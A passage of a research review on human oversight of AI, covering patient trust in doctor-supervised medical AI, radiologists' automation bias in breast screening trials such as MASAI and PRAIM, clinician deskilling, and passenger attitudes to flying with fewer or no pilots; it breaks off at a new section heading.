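Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people were less likely to use healthcare, and would pay less for it, if an AI provided it. They traced this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that an AI will overlook what is particular to a patient. People who thought of themselves as more unusual resisted more strongly. In the ninth study, the resistance disappeared when the AI only supported a human provider's decision. This fits uniqueness neglect, because a doctor who makes the decision can allow for whatever the software leaves out, such as a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of blood transfusions.

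Patients surveyed in Cologne also said they were more comfortable with medical AI if a doctor supervised it. Lennartz, Dratsch and colleagues (2021), in *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, questioned 229 people who were due to have a CT or MRI scan in early 2020. On a five-point scale, their average comfort with AI in diagnosis was 3.90 if a doctor supervised it and 1.64 if nobody did. For treatment planning, the figures were 3.77 and 1.57.

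The same patients apparently thought AI fairly capable but still didn't want it working unsupervised, so a low opinion of the technology doesn't explain this gap. They rated its ability to make an accurate diagnosis at 3.27 on average, not very far below the 3.91 they gave doctors.

Both findings date from before ChatGPT, when "medical AI" probably brought to mind a machine that reads scans.

### Studies in which the doctor made no difference

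Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people the same four short exchanges from a health platform, about smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. They told one group that the answers came from a doctor, another that they came from an AI-supported chatbot, and a third that they came from a chatbot whose answers a doctor had "revised and supplemented".

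In the first of two experiments, people rated the doctor's answers as more reliable than the chatbot's by 0.28 standard deviations, and more reliable than the doctor-reviewed chatbot's by 0.29. The doctor's review therefore did not make the chatbot's answers seem more reliable. The pattern was the same in the second experiment, which used a sample representative of the UK population. Participants in that experiment were also less willing to follow advice when AI was involved, whether or not a doctor had reviewed it.

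The "human + AI" label was accurate, since ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a doctor had edited and checked them. People therefore thought less of the answers when they heard the truth than when they believed a doctor alone had written them.

Participants' behaviour was less clear-cut than their stated views. At the end of the second experiment, they could save a link to the platform. About 19 per cent did so when they thought doctors ran it, 18.5 per cent when it was a chatbot and 23 per cent when it was a chatbot with a doctor's review. These results show no sign that AI put people off, though the differences could all be due to chance, and saving a link is very different from following medical advice.

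Guo and Chen (2025), in *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians*, got a similar result from 249 people who judged consultations about AIDS or heart disease. Average trust in the diagnosis was about 4.8 for a human doctor and between 4.3 and 4.6 for AI, with or without a doctor involved. Explaining the diagnosis raised trust in all three cases.

In *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, Chen and Cui (2025) described a doctor of average experience to 1,762 US adults in June 2024 and asked how likely they would be to seek the doctor's help. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.63 if the doctor used no AI and 0.50 if the description didn't mention AI. It fell to 0.34 if the doctor used AI "such as ChatGPT" to a moderate extent, and to 0.30 if the doctor used it extensively. Trust in the doctor also fell.

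Their main analysis combines the two groups without AI, which makes the drop about 0.25, but part of that comes from the appeal of a doctor who rules AI out. Compared with a doctor who doesn't mention AI, which is what a patient would usually encounter, the drop is still large, at about 0.18.

### Compared with what?

Chen and Cui's experiment included Doctor M in every version, so it shows what people think AI takes away from a doctor's care but can't show whether they prefer supervised AI to AI alone. Patients in the Cologne survey did make that comparison. Both results can be true if people like a doctor alone best, a doctor with AI less, and AI alone least.

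Some of the studies tested both comparisons, and those are harder to reconcile. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, review the earlier experiments and count Longoni and colleagues' work among those in which people accepted a doctor with AI about as readily as a doctor alone. The results then line up as follows:

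| Study | Doctor and AI, compared with AI alone | Doctor and AI, compared with a doctor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Longoni and colleagues, ninth study | Better | About the same |
| Lennartz and colleagues | Much better | Not asked |
| Reis and colleagues | No clear difference | Worse |
| Guo and Chen | No clear difference | Worse |
| Chen and Cui | Not tested | Worse |

The results in the second and last rows differ because the studies made different comparisons. The studies in the first and third rows made the same comparisons and got opposite results, so the choice of comparison can't explain that difference.

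Chance isn't a good explanation either. Reis and colleagues' first experiment had 350 people per label, so it could have missed a benefit of perhaps 0.15 standard deviations from the doctor's review, but the gap in Cologne was more than ten times that.

Uniqueness neglect, the concern that AI will overlook what is distinctive about a patient, also does little to explain why participants in the experiments by Reis and colleagues objected to AI advice. Longoni and colleagues found that this concern disappeared when the AI was treating somebody else, and the participants in the Reis experiments were reading other people's questions. This suggests that people also have some other objection to AI advice.

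### Who is in charge

The doctors in these studies played different roles. In Longoni and colleagues' ninth study, the human provider made the decision and the AI supported it. In the experiments by Reis and colleagues, the chatbot wrote the answer and the doctor revised it. Similarly, in the experiments on public services, people thought the process fairer when a civil servant made the decision with an AI's advice, but not when a person merely supervised the AI's decisions.

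Researchers can easily lose this distinction when they turn findings into recommendations. In its summary of the 2019 work, NYU Stern, the business school where Bonezzi is a professor, recommends getting doctors to "verify and endorse" what the AI proposes. That is closer to the doctor-reviewed chatbot, which gained nothing from the review, than to an AI that supports a doctor's own decision.

People also seem to care whether the doctor or the AI makes the diagnosis first. Kirchberger (2026), in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, asked 524 US adults which arrangement they would trust most for a complex diagnosis. About 27 per cent chose a doctor who makes the diagnosis and then uses AI to confirm it, while only 8 per cent chose an AI whose diagnosis a doctor then reviews.

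Schaffernak and colleagues tested this more directly in two experiments with 489 and 570 people in Germany. Participants imagined themselves as patients at four eye clinics where the doctor always made the final decision. Their average trust in the decision was 5.37 out of 7 when the AI only highlighted features in images of the retina, and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. They also worried more that the AI would neglect what was unique about them when it suggested a diagnosis.

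The second experiment varied when the doctor looked at the AI's output. People rated the AI that suggested a diagnosis lower if the doctor considered its output alongside the images, but not if the doctor had examined the images independently first. Many explained in their own words that a wrong suggestion might bias the doctor. This fear is sensible, but judging first may protect against bias less than patients assume. When volunteers in Spain rated defendants' guilt before seeing an AI's wrong rating, most of the advantage of judging first disappeared once they had seen it.

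The effect was also modest. Willingness to follow the doctor's advice differed by only 0.2 points in the first experiment, which could be chance. People can evidently have doubts about how a doctor reached a decision and still intend to follow the advice.

People can be less willing to see a doctor who uses AI even when the doctor is clearly in charge. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the same three researchers who tested the chatbot labels, showed 1,276 US adults fictitious advertisements for family doctors. Average willingness to make an appointment was 3.61 out of 5 when the advertisement didn't mention AI, and about 3.15 when it said the doctor used AI for diagnosis or treatment. It was 3.32 when the doctor used AI only for administration, even though that leaves medical decisions to the doctor.

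Participants rated the doctor who used AI for administrative work as slightly less competent, trustworthy and empathic. Perhaps they took the mention of AI as a sign of the doctor's priorities. If so, patients may be reacting to those apparent priorities rather than to any risk from the AI, and supervision wouldn't address that.

A UK experiment by Nurek and Kostopoulou found the opposite. *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* (Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experiment's 730 participants were more satisfied with doctors who used a computerised diagnostic aid, and more likely to recommend them. The aid gave the doctor a list of possible diagnoses and recommended a test to rule out a serious disease. This was more specific and more obviously useful than helping with "evaluating symptoms", which was roughly all that people knew about Doctor M's use of ChatGPT.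 Patients may regard AI as extra care when they can see what it is for, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### One option or two

The patients in Cologne rated supervised and unsupervised AI on the same questionnaire, so they would notice that only one involved a doctor. In the study by Reis and colleagues, the people who rated a doctor-reviewed chatbot never saw the unreviewed version, so they had less reason to count the review in the chatbot's favor.

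Kühne and colleagues surveyed 3,030 people in Germany between December 2023 and February 2024. Each person read one description of an AI system for diagnosis and one for treatment. The descriptions randomly varied who made the decisions, what the system cost, how often it was wrong and whether doctors could trace its reasoning. Support for the diagnostic system was 0.41 points lower on a seven-point scale when the AI decided alone than when doctors decided. This difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation, slightly larger than what Reis and colleagues could have missed. The gap in Cologne was about eight times as large.

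This comparison somewhat understates the effect of supervision, because Kühne and colleagues split supervision into two features. Support fell by another 0.86 points if doctors couldn't trace the AI's reasoning and nobody monitored it, compared with a traceable system under constant monitoring. Support for an AI that decides alone and unmonitored would fall by about 1.3 points in all, or two-thirds of a standard deviation. The Cologne patients may have pictured something like that when they read "without supervision", but their gap was still more than twice as large.

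So it's plausible that side-by-side ratings inflate the effect of supervision, but they can't explain all of it. Longoni and colleagues found resistance to medical AI both when people judged one provider and when they compared two. In the experiment on illegal holiday lets, each participant saw only one arrangement, and a civil servant's involvement still raised fairness ratings by more than a point out of seven. To settle this, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to rate one arrangement and others to rate both, with the same wording throughout.

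Surveys that list all the options together don't even agree on whether people want AI involved. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, collected answers from 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries during 2023. Patients chose who should make a diagnosis if AI and doctors were equally accurate:

| Who should make the diagnosis | Share of patients |
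|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 6.6% |
| Both together, with doctors making the final decision | 72.9% |
| Both together, with equal authority | 13.6% |
| Both together, with AI making the final decision | 2.5% |
| AI alone | 4.4% |

In Kirchberger's survey, by contrast, 63 per cent said they would most trust a doctor relying only on their own expertise. Busch and colleagues questioned patients in hospital waiting rooms around the world, whereas Kirchberger used an American online panel that was two-thirds male and rather well-off. The questions also differed. Someone may want a doctor to have every available tool and still put most trust in the doctor's own judgement for a "complex diagnosis". Neither sample was random, so neither figure is a good estimate for a whole population.

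Few people in either survey wanted the AI to lead. This preference was fairly consistent across regions. In a joint diagnosis, 77 per cent of the patients in Europe and 67 per cent in Asia wanted doctors to have the final say.

### How much accuracy matters

Patients, like the residents who compared systems for visas and parking permits, seem to care more about an AI's accuracy than about who supervises it. In the German experiment, support for an AI that was wrong less often than doctors was about 1.5 points higher than support for one that was wrong more often. This difference was more than three times the effect of letting doctors make the decisions.

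A Danish study by Ploug and colleagues, described by Kühne and colleagues, is a counterexample. About 1,000 people chose between hypothetical hospitals that used AI. Whether doctors had ultimate responsibility for diagnosis and treatment mattered more to them than any other factor in the study, including accuracy. Perhaps people value a doctor who answers for the result more than one who "collaborates" with an AI. The finding might also reflect the fact that participants compared hospitals side by side, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

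Longoni and colleagues' own data show that accuracy can outweigh a preference for humans. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed the data and found that people preferred the human only when the human and the AI had performed equally well in the past. When people knew that the AI had performed better, they clearly preferred it, even without a doctor involved.

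Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, tested accuracy and a doctor's involvement in the same experiment. They asked 2,675 US adults in early 2021 to imagine that they might have leukaemia or sleep apnoea, and to choose between getting a second opinion from a specialist and getting one from a clinic where a machine would do all the analysis. After the responses were weighted to match the US population, 53 per cent chose the specialist and 47 per cent the AI clinic.

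For some participants, the family doctor promised to explain the results and incorporate them into a final opinion. The others would receive the diagnosis and instructions in an electronic message. The promise had no significant effect on how many chose the AI clinic. This is an imperfect test of supervision, because the family doctor made the same promise about the specialist's results. Still, if people avoided the AI clinic because no doctor would think about its output, the promise should have moved some of them from the specialist to the AI clinic.

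The odds of choosing the AI clinic were 1.48 times as high if the family doctor said that studies had proved the AI more accurate than specialists. That is enough to raise the share of a group choosing the clinic from 45 to about 55 per cent. The odds rose by about a quarter if the doctor presented the AI clinic as the usual choice with appointments already available, and by a similar amount if a trained counsellor at the clinic would listen to the patient for 45 minutes.

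The counsellor had no stated power over the diagnosis, so this wasn't supervision either. But it suggests another way to ease the fear of being treated as an average case. People may want somebody to listen to them more than they want the AI to have more data. Telling them that the AI would tailor its advice using 36 measurements of them had no significant effect, although Longoni and colleagues had found that describing AI care as personalised removed the concern.

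### Whether patients trust the right advice

None of this shows that a doctor's supervision helps patients accept good advice and reject bad advice. Reis and colleagues kept the advice identical, and a doctor had checked all of it, so they could measure only how much people trusted it.

Supervision matters most when the doctor and the AI disagree. In the Cologne survey, 67 per cent of patients wanted to follow the doctor if the two disagreed about a diagnosis, 3 per cent wanted to follow the AI, and most of the rest were undecided. The question included no information about how accurate either was. With the earlier figures for DocBot, the AI would be right in 18 of 26 disagreements and the doctor in the other 8, so always siding with the doctor would be a mistake.

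Patients who lack medical knowledge often judge advice by whether it sounds right. In the experiment reported in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), people found advice more credible when they thought it came from a nurse rather than an AI, but whether the advice was intuitive mattered more, particularly when the risks were high. Intuitive advice may still be wrong, and a patient may most need to hear something counterintuitive. A professional's name on the advice helps patients tell good advice from bad only if the professional has corrected the errors.

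Many people doubt that doctors will check AI's work carefully. In Kirchberger's survey, 81 per cent were very or extremely concerned that future doctors would rely too much on AI without questioning its results, and 94 per cent said it was at least very important to their trust that doctors had formal training in the AI's limitations. Similar doubts might explain why a doctor's review did so little to improve people's opinion of the chatbot's answers in the experiments by Reis and colleagues, though they didn't ask about this. Someone who suspects that the doctor only skimmed an answer has no reason to trust it more than an unreviewed one.

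## Do doctors who supervise AI catch its errors?

Most people in Kirchberger's survey feared that doctors would rely on AI without questioning its results. Breast screening is the best place to find out whether they do, because programmes screen hundreds of thousands of women and later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers that doctors missed. The software can overlook a cancer or flag a healthy breast as suspicious, and experienced doctors are generally better at catching the false alarms than the missed cancers.

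### How MASAI divided the work

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. The second reader finds some extra cancers, but doubles the reading work at a time when radiologists are scarce. In a Swedish trial called MASAI, AI software decided which scans needed a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this kind of screening or the usual double reading without AI.

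The trial's interim safety analysis, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, describes the steps:

1. The software gives each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, on a scale meant to put about a tenth of scans at each score.
2. One radiologist reads the scans that score 1 to 9. Two read those that score 10, and the second can see the first one's verdict.
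3. The radiologist sees the score from the start, reads the scan, and only then turns on the software's marks around suspicious areas. Only scans that score 8 or more can have marks.
4. The radiologist clears the woman, recalls her for further tests or refers the scan to a meeting, where two radiologists decide together.
5. The riskiest 1 per cent or so of scans carry a special flag. Radiologists have instructions to recall these women unless the alarm is obviously false.

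The software can't recall or clear anyone by itself. Only 7 per cent of scans in the AI group scored 10, so nearly all the women had one reader instead of two.

The first four rows below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The others come from the trial's final results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

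| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI found 29 per cent more cancers than those working without it (margin of error 9 to 51 per cent), with 44 per cent fewer readings and almost no increase in false alarms.

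The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that come to light before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, which could easily be chance. The trial aimed to show that the rate was unlikely to be more than 20 per cent higher with AI, and it narrowly succeeded, as the margin of error extended to 18 per cent higher.

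The higher sensitivity, meaning the share of all known cancers that screening found, needs careful interpretation. AI screening found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers, which turned up later (about 82 with AI and 93 without). The known totals are 420 cancers with AI and 355 without, although two random groups of the same size should have started with about the same number.

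Some of that gap may be chance. The rest would be cancers that had not yet come to light in the other group, or never would have. Finding a cancer early may save a life, but finding one that would never have come to light leads to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, and that AI screening found no more of the least aggressive early growths. That's encouraging, but later screening rounds are needed to show how many of the extra cancers were worth finding.

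### What the radiologists added

MASAI compared supervised AI with doctors who had no AI. No group had AI alone, so the trial can't show how much difference the supervision made. The interim analysis of the first 80,000 women partly answers this, because it breaks down the results by risk score.

Radiologists recalled only 416 of the 2,875 women whose scans scored 10, and 208 of those they recalled had cancer. Despite their instructions, they recalled only 189 of the 490 with the special flag, of whom 136 had cancer. Automatically recalling every woman with a score of 10 would have meant 3,800 recalls in the full trial, more than three times as many as the radiologists made. The radiologists evidently spared many women a needless recall, but we can't tell from these figures whether they also sent home some women with cancer.

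The trial provides much less evidence about whether radiologists catch cancers that the software rated as unlikely. Among 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists found six cancers, or about one in every 5,000 scans. At 50 scans an hour, the speed that Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist would read for about 100 hours to find one. Nobody knows how many cancers those scans contained, so we can't calculate what share the radiologists caught. The trial could have succeeded even if radiologists had cleared every low-scoring scan unread, because the AI group would have had 238 cancers on record instead of 244, still well above the 203 in the other group.

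### When radiologists choose whether to use AI

The German study PRAIM was larger than MASAI but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed the screening of 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each scan independently, and each could choose to use a viewer with AI. The AI tagged the least suspicious 57 per cent of scans as "normal". For the most suspicious 1.5 per cent, a "safety net" alert appeared only after the radiologist judged the scan to be clear.

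The adjusted cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women when at least one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer and 5.7 when neither did, a difference of 17.6 per cent. Recall rates were about the same.

The adjustment greatly affects the results. Without it, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0, a difference of only about 8 per cent, and the recall rate was 16 per cent higher with AI. Eisemann and colleagues had good reason to adjust, because some radiologists read the scans tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the group without AI. They switched partly because the AI viewer at first couldn't zoom in on all four images at once.

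The researchers could correct for which radiologists had read a scan and whether the AI had tagged it as normal, but not for unrecorded reasons, such as a radiologist switching viewers after noticing something odd. They also ran a check that should have found no effect. It found a difference of 0.8 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, so a hidden bias of several per cent remains possible. Interval cancers will take longer to count. The most likely explanation is still that AI helped, especially given the MASAI results, but the 17.6 per cent figure is much less certain than a randomised result would be.

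PRAIM recorded in unusual detail how doctors and software handled each other's mistakes. The software's safety-net alert appeared on 2,233 scans that a radiologist had been about to clear. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, though the second radiologist might have caught some of those cancers anyway. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up will show how often those rejections were correct.

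Radiologists using AI also found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans that the software had tagged as normal, and recalled 1,905 women to find them. In the group without AI, the software tagged 107,164 scans as normal, but radiologists couldn't see the tags. They found 25 cancers among those scans, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 per 10,000 when radiologists could see the tags.

This would be expected if the tag made radiologists less watchful, and their median reading time was 16 seconds for scans tagged as normal, compared with 30 seconds for scans with no tag or alert. But the counts are so small that chance could just about explain the gap, and radiologists could also have produced the same pattern by moving worrying scans to the other viewer.

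### When the AI is wrong

To measure error-catching properly, researchers have to know which outputs are wrong, and the simplest way is to plant the errors themselves. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that radiologists graded correctly:

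| Radiologists | AI's suggestion right | AI's suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But the drop doesn't measure only the harm done by wrong suggestions. The radiologists saw a suggestion for every scan, so the figures of about 80 per cent may include some help from the AI, and we don't know how they would have done alone. The scale also has several grades, so a wrong grade doesn't always mean a missed cancer.

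In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the NHS screening programme in Britain read 60 cases without AI, and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it.

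False alarms had the opposite effect. The AI wrongly marked the scans of 14 healthy women, and the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. If readers simply followed the AI, this share would probably have fallen. Each mark came with a suspicion score out of 100, and readers may have taken a low score as reassurance. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal scan with marks scoring 10 and 35. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without AI, and two did with AI.

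The study was small, and everyone used the AI in the second round, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. The AI was also wrong on nearly half of the cases, far more often than in a clinic, which might have made the readers warier than usual. In real screening, a radiologist may go weeks without seeing the software miss a cancer, and so has little reason to stay vigilant.

Less experienced doctors seem vulnerable to false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain. Where the AI had raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 7 of 30 scans unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both with and without AI.

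So experience seems to protect doctors from false alarms better than from omissions. An expert can examine a mark and reject it, but when the software marks nothing, the doctor has to search the whole image for a mistake that probably isn't there. According to AuntMinnie, the researchers behind the NHS study want makers to tune their software to miss fewer cancers, because readers may be able to dismiss the extra false alarms. Those alarms would take time, as reading took 34 seconds with four or more marks and 25 with none.

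### How AI can help doctors who miss its errors

MASAI found that radiologists detect more cancers with AI, and Taib and colleagues found that they detect far fewer of the cancers that the AI misses. Both can be true. A trial counts every cancer, and a good AI system marks most of them. The drop from 71 to 39 per cent in the NHS study covers only the cancers that the system missed. If the AI misses a share m of cancers, then:

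share of cancers found = (1 − m) × (share found among those the AI marks) + m × (share found among those it misses)

(The formula for a supervisor's final error rate adds up in the same way.) Suppose that 10,000 women have 80 cancers between them, about the rate in MASAI, and that the AI marks 72 and misses 8. Suppose also that doctors find the missed ones at the rates measured in the NHS study, and that their overall sensitivity is what it was in MASAI. The rest follows:

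| Cancers found | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Of the 72 that the AI marks | 53 | 61 |
| Of the 8 that the AI misses | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 59 | 64 |

Five more women get an early diagnosis, even though the doctors have become half as good at catching what the AI misses. A trial that reports only totals would not reveal that the doctors had become worse at this.

The decline would start to matter if the AI got worse. If a software update or a new make of X-ray machine caused it to miss 24 of the 80 cancers, and doctors relied on it as before, they would find about 57 cancers, two fewer than with no AI. Their supervision would fail to protect patients from the AI's new errors. Software updates and new machines are routine, and the makers of PRAIM's software replaced its AI models three times during the study.

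### Overruling the AI when it is right

Doctors can also trust AI too little. In ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 54,991 women, both AI and radiologists read the scans, and doctors discussed any scan that either had flagged. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports that the doctors recalled 14.2 per cent of the women flagged by radiologists, but only 4.6 per cent of those flagged by the AI. Yet 22 per cent of the women recalled after the AI flagged them had cancer, compared with 3.4 per cent of those recalled after a radiologist did.

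Multiplying these figures gives about one cancer for every 100 AI flags and one for every 200 radiologist flags. So the doctors acted a third as often on flags that were twice as likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis. This doesn't mean they should have recalled many more women, because if they were good at picking out the few AI flags that mattered, there may have been hardly any cancers among the flags they dismissed.

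*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) compared how doctors treat an AI system's opinion with how they treat a colleague's. Four radiologists gave second readings of scans from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reading came from either an AI system or another radiologist, and the second readers knew which in only half of the cases.

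Second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first reading if it came from the AI rather than a radiologist. They also made corrections in more cases when they knew the source (19.1 per cent) than when they didn't (13.6 per cent). But they dismissed 13 correct findings of cancer, apparently all from the AI. The final decision was right 80.8 per cent of the time after an AI's first reading and 85.0 per cent after a radiologist's. The gap arose mainly because the AI had raised more false alarms than the second readers could clear.

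These radiologists look far more sceptical than those in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because of their preparation. Sossavi and colleagues gave them a page on the AI's accuracy and typical failures, whereas the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment started with ten correct suggestions in a row.

### Advice from language models

A language model can give a doctor a whole diagnosis with reasons, which may be harder to doubt than a mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had already had training in AI. The researchers gave all the doctors six written cases and randomly assigned them either error-free advice from a language model or advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The doctors could choose whether to consult the advice. Those with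 the flawed advice scored 73 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 85 per cent, a gap of 14 points after adjustment.

That gap is an average over all six cases, and the advice was sound in three of them. If the sound advice helped both groups equally, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the other three. Neither training nor the freedom to ignore the model was enough to protect these doctors from its errors.

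Warnings about possible errors can help doctors supervise AI. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 AI-trained doctors judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored significantly higher. But because the traffic light also relied on AI, it would presumably be green if all the models made the same mistake.

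In these trials the doctor could ignore the model. Some newer systems need a doctor's approval before the patient receives a diagnosis or plan. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested one from Google that interviews patients by text but may not give them individual medical advice. It drafts a diagnosis and plan, which a primary care doctor then edits or approves.

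In 60 scenarios with actors as patients, the final decisions were better when the AI interviewed the patient and wrote the draft than when nurse practitioners, physician assistants or other doctors did both under the same restrictions. The clinicians were not used to those restrictions, which probably made them look worse than they are. Like MASAI, the comparison also measures the drafting and the checking together, so a better draft can lead to a better decision even if the supervising doctor catches no more errors than with a clinician's draft.

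### Keeping the skill to supervise

Doctors can catch what the AI misses only if they can still detect disease without it. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, names colonoscopy and breast screening as the fields with the strongest evidence that AI helps doctors detect disease. The best-known sign that doctors may get worse at working without AI also comes from colonoscopy.

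*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres in Poland that began using AI to spot growths in the bowel. It compares only examinations done without AI, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced it and 648 in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. The estimated drop is six percentage points, with a margin of error from about 2 to 10 points.

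The study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the drop in detection. The patients before and after were different people, and other changes at the centres over those months, such as a heavier workload, could also have lowered detection. Three months is also very little time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to flag something, and searched less actively when it was off. Reduced attention would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but it would do the same harm until then.

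The finding also matters for interpreting the trials, because the radiologists in MASAI had learned to read mammograms without AI, and most had more than five years' experience. Their results show what AI can do when radiologists like these supervise it. Lång and colleagues themselves warn that evidence of safety could eventually lead to over-reliance, and nobody has yet run such a trial with radiologists who learned to read mammograms with AI.

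## Do passengers want a human operator, and does one make the journey safer?

Airline passengers cannot check how well the plane is being flown. Many passengers therefore say they want a person on board who can take over, though fewer seem to insist on this once they hear that a service has a better safety record without a human operator. An operator makes the journey safer only if they are paying attention and have time to act. In a car, they may have to notice a danger and brake within two or three seconds.

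### How many pilots passengers want

Large airliners must currently have at least two pilots, and manufacturers have been looking for ways to fly them with one. In *Passenger Attitudes to Flying on a Single-Pilot Commercial Aircraft*, Stewart and Harris (2019) asked 117 people in the UK whether they would take a short flight with a single pilot. Of the 109 people in the main analysis, 46 per cent were willing, 49 per cent were not and the rest were undecided.

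Before the survey, 18 people discussed the idea in focus groups. Some distrusted the technology, but many worried about the remaining pilot, who might have a heart attack, get tired or make a mistake that nobody caught. Every group brought up the 2015 Germanwings crash, a murder-suicide by one of the airline's pilots. So passengers seem to want a second pilot partly to supervise the first. Several said they would feel better if somebody on the ground could take over, then wondered what would happen if the connection failed or somebody hacked it.

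Stewart and Harris correctly predicted whether 86 per cent of respondents would fly, using their attitudes to three things: the pilot's condition, the technology, and the ticket price and airline. That's less impressive than it sounds, because eight of the 14 questions measuring those attitudes already asked whether people would be "willing to fly" under some condition, such as a fare cut of 50 per cent.

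They also didn't ask how willing people were to fly with two pilots, so their survey can't show how much the missing pilot mattered. Hanaran, Angelo and colleagues (2024) asked this in *Measuring willingness to fly onboard aircraft equipped with two pilots*. Their 254 online participants gave average ratings of 1.01 for two pilots, 0.97 for one pilot with ordinary automation and 0.96 for one pilot with AI. The differences were not statistically significant.

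This is surprising, since people who rate several options side by side usually notice how they differ. Perhaps the participants cared little about the second pilot. But paid online participants who answer carelessly would also produce three nearly equal averages, so the study should be repeated before an airline relies on the result.

Far fewer people accept an aircraft with no pilot at all. Surveys have asked passengers about this since at least 2003, but their questions and samples differ too much to show whether acceptance is rising or falling. Stewart and Harris cite surveys in which 10.5 per cent of respondents were willing to fly on one in 2003 and 34.8 per cent in 2015, and they take the increase as a sign that attitudes were changing. The bank UBS reported a share of 17 per cent in 2017, and *Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft* (2025) reported 23 per cent in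 a survey of 312 passengers.

In the 2025 survey, only 23 per cent of respondents said they would definitely or probably board a pilotless aircraft, but 78 per cent said they would be likely or highly likely to do so if such aircraft had a better safety record than those with human pilots. Patients similarly preferred an AI that had outperformed doctors. Many passengers apparently want a pilot because they believe one makes the flight safer, and would fly without one if they stopped believing that.

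However, the hypothetical question asked respondents to assume the safety record, and real passengers would have to be convinced that it exists. The researchers also recruited the sample online and through social media, and 93 per cent of respondents were aged 18 to 34. Older passengers may be harder to persuade, and so may pilots, who have their jobs to consider as well as safety. Of the 15 pilots who took part, 14 agreed that automation had made flying safer, but 12 opposed removing pilots from the cockpit.

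### An operator on board or somewhere else

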